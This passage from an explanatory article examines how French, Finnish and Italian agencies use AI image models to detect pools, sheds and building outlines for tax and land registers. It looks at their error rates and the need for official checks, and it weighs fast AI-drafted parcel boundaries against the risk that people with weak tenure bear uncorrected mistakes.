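| Under 6% not confirmed | Owners in the pilot who did not confirm that their pool was taxable | DGFiP |

The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If only 40% of detections were correct, 148,700 taxable pools would imply about 370,000 detections, far more than 208,800. Software may have removed some before officials saw them, but neither Guegan nor Pirès Beaune and Amiel mention such a step. The third figure is lower because it covers only errors that remained after an official's check. It may also be too low, since some owners may have accepted a wrong claim to avoid an argument.

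The DGFiP chose to tolerate many false detections. It told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that a stricter setting would have missed untaxed property, and that officials reject the false cases anyway. The expected revenue supports this choice. The DGFiP expected about €40 million from the 148,700 pools, or €269 each. With 60% of detections false, officials check an average of 2.5 detections for each taxable pool, so if each check takes ten minutes, they spend 25 minutes to bring in €269.

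The same setting would be indefensible if the software sent the letters itself. It has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for taxable structures and assigned pools to the wrong household, typically when a pool was closer to a neighbour's house than to its owner's. In France's overseas departments, the authority delayed introducing the system until the model had learned to ignore blue roofs.

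Officials cannot settle every case from a photograph. A pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and impossible to move without demolishing it, so officials often have to discuss the details with the owner. Owners who fail to declare on time risk a €150 fine, so they need to answer even a letter sent by mistake.

No independent audit of the system's errors appears to exist. In June 2025, Pirès Beaune and Amiel judged that it was too early for a full assessment and asked for a report to Parliament. A useful audit would include a random sample of parcels that the software did not flag, as well as cases that officials validated.

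### Small buildings and fewer surveyors

The French tax authority is now looking for verandas and garden sheds as well. Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* (2026) reports that it is particularly targeting sheds of 10 to 15 m². The authority expects to find hundreds of thousands of undeclared structures and recover about €100 million, according to The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*. An official must still check each case before the authority acts.

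Measurement errors matter more for small structures. France's development tax exempts constructions of 5 m² or less, and the law measures floor area from the inside of the walls. Suppose a shed is 2.2 m square inside, or 4.84 m². With walls 5 cm thick and a roof that overhangs by 10 cm on each side, its roof is 2.5 m square, or 6.25 m². The shed is exempt, but its roof outline is above the limit. For a house, the outline leaves out every floor above the ground floor, so it can understate the taxable area.

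The DGFiP is adding AI outlines to the cadastral map too. Its *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025) explains that software squares the outlines, calculates their offset from the existing map and moves them to fit. Staff then review buildings that the map lacks. Accepted buildings get their own symbol and a code meaning "seen from the sky", so later users can tell them from buildings that a surveyor measured on the ground. The DGFiP expected to add about 280,000 buildings and pools in a third of departments at the end of 2025.

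Other land agencies should copy that label. Moving an outline to fit the cadastral map helps assign it to the right parcel, but it does not prove that the outline or the map is in the right place on the ground. If the map is off by 2 m, the moved outline will be too.

France also has fewer surveyors to notice such problems than it once did. Full-time cadastral surveyor posts fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025, a decline that began before the AI project. Trade unions told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that the AI outlines were imprecise and that surveyors might end up mostly checking screens. The authority replied that it had reaffirmed the surveyors' role and raised recruitment. If the number of flagged buildings grows faster than the staff, each building will get less attention, even if a rule requires someone to check them all.

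### When the map and the image disagree

Finland's National Land Survey used AI-generated building outlines to look for errors in its topographic database, which records buildings but not land rights. *GeoAI for Topographic Data Accuracy Enhancement* (Zhu, Raninen and Hattula, 2024) describes a model that produces the outlines from aerial photographs and laser measurements of height. Software then compares the outlines with the database and flags buildings that seem misplaced, missing or demolished.

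| Test area | Buildings in the database | Flagged as missing from it | Flagged as demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oulu | 28,642 | 209 | 11.4% |
| Jyväskylä, urban area | 22,081 | 425 | 10.2% |
| Riihimäki | 11,546 | 175 | 8.7% |
| Jyväskylä, more rural area | 11,840 | 581 | 19.6% |
| Ylivieska, mostly forest | 7,701 | 271 | 29.7% |

It is unlikely that three in ten of Ylivieska's buildings had been demolished. The software flags a building as demolished when it is in the database but the model doesn't detect it, and the model sometimes misses small houses among trees. An agency that deleted every flagged building could remove many standing homes from its records, mostly in forest villages.

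People therefore checked the Finnish results twice, first comparing the model's outlines with the photographs, then comparing the proposed corrections with the database. The mapping team found the flags very useful, especially where the old data was poor, but Zhu, Raninen and Hattula do not report what share of the flags were correct.

The model's map and the database can also disagree when both are right. The mapping team found that a building demolished after the photograph was taken could appear as missing from the database, because staff had correctly deleted it. Some outlines differed because the model traced roofs, including covered terraces, while the database sometimes recorded the base of the walls.

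In an Italian experiment, Seccaroni and D'Uva used AI to look for unauthorised buildings in historic villages (*AI-Driven Detection of Unauthorized Buildings to Protect Hamlet Heritage in Fragile Territories*, 2025). They placed a point inside each registered building on an aerial photograph and had Meta's Segment Anything, a general-purpose model, outline whatever was there. They counted the result as a match if it overlapped the building's outline in the land register by more than 75%, and as a discrepancy if it overlapped less.

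Seccaroni and D'Uva found two buildings that looked like permanent homes but were missing from the cadastre. That could mean illegal construction or an outdated record, so the finding justifies an inquiry but not a penalty. They give no error rates, and it is unclear how reliably their method would find an unregistered building standing alone, because it places its points only inside registered buildings.

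The 75% rule depends heavily on position. If the Lublin shift moved a 10 m by 10 m house without changing its size, the two outlines would overlap by only 56%, and the rule would flag a house that nobody had altered. Seccaroni and D'Uva similarly consider satellite images unsuitable for precise comparison because a slanted view distorts them. The errors in their own study came instead from solar panels and roofs of mixed materials, which led the model to split a building or leave part of it out.

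In some cases, the AI outline fitted the photograph better than the cadastral one, which was too simple, misaligned or incomplete. An official who finds a mismatch should therefore consider whether the building has changed, the model is wrong, or the register is wrong. The owner should not have to pay to correct a mistake in the register.

### Draft boundaries where no register exists

In France, Finland and Italy, officials can compare an AI outline with an existing record. Where no record exists, an agency could have a model draft parcel boundaries along the walls, hedges, ditches and paths visible in an image. The model cannot detect boundaries that people agreed on but never marked on the ground, such as a line agreed between two brothers.

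Building footprints can help staff find mistakes in these draft parcel boundaries. A boundary that cuts through a house is suspicious, and a draft parcel with six houses may be several parcels. The agency should first correct any shift that the footprints share, or it will find many boundaries that only seem to cut through houses.

People who know the land then have to confirm or correct the draft. A careful procedure could work like this:

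1. **Announce the visit.** The team gives the date well in advance, by radio and at meetings as well as on paper, so that absent holders can return or send someone.
2. **Walk the boundary.** Both neighbours point out the line before they see the model's version. The team marks it on a printed image, and leaves it open if they disagree.
3. **Record every claim.** The team asks about spouses, tenants, absent relatives and people who graze animals or cross the land, instead of writing down one head of household.
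4. **Display the result.** The map and the list of claims stay in a local public place for perhaps 60 days, and staff read them aloud at meetings. Putting the names online would expose people for little benefit.
5. **Hear objections.** Anyone can object free of charge, in speech or writing, to someone outside the mapping team. The agency does not register the disputed parcel until that person has decided.

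Agreement between two neighbours is good evidence of where their boundary lies, but their agreement can also harm someone else. They might divide a widow's plot while she is away, or close a path that a third family uses to reach water. Public display of the agreed boundaries gives other people a chance to notice.

### The case for speed, and who bears the errors

Supporters of fit-for-purpose land administration argue that a register should be accurate enough for its use and improve later. Suppose a district has 50,000 parcels. Teams measuring every corner precisely register 10,000 a year, while teams marking boundaries on images register all 50,000 in one year. With the precise method, the last families wait five years without a document to show a developer or a relative who claims their land.

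Precision also matters less on large parcels. A 1 m error in the position of one side of a field 100 m wide changes its area by 1%, which few farmers would pay a surveyor to correct. On an urban plot 8 m wide, the same error changes the area by 12.5%. An agency can therefore use images for fields and spend its surveying budget in crowded settlements.

The strongest objection concerns who gets errors corrected. Suppose 3% of the 50,000 entries contain a serious mistake, whether the holder's tenure is secure or weak. Secure holders notice and correct 90% of theirs. People with weak tenure, such as informal settlers and widows on a husband's family land, correct only 30%, because they may not hear about the display or may be afraid to object:

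| | Secure tenure | Weak tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Mistakes at first | 1,350 | 150 |
| Mistakes after objections | 135 | 105 |
| Share of parcels still wrong | 0.3% | 2.1% |

In this example, people with weak tenure hold a tenth of the parcels, but 44% of the remaining mistakes affect them. The register as a whole looks excellent, with fewer than 0.5% of entries wrong. A family that has lost its claim may be worse off than if there were no register, because the person who took the land now has an official document.

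This is a reason to accept imprecise boundaries, but not to take less care in deciding rights. Measuring a boundary to within 2 m instead of 10 cm can save a lot of money, and a surveyor can refine the measurement later. Skipping the visit, the display or the hearing saves much less, and the resulting mistakes are harder to undo. The agency could also make entries provisional for several years, so that someone who was absent can still object without having to overturn a final title.

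As with complaints about a building map, there can be many errors even when few people object. The agency should also visit a random sample of parcels that drew no objections, with extra visits in informal settlements and among tenants, and ask whether people knew about the display.
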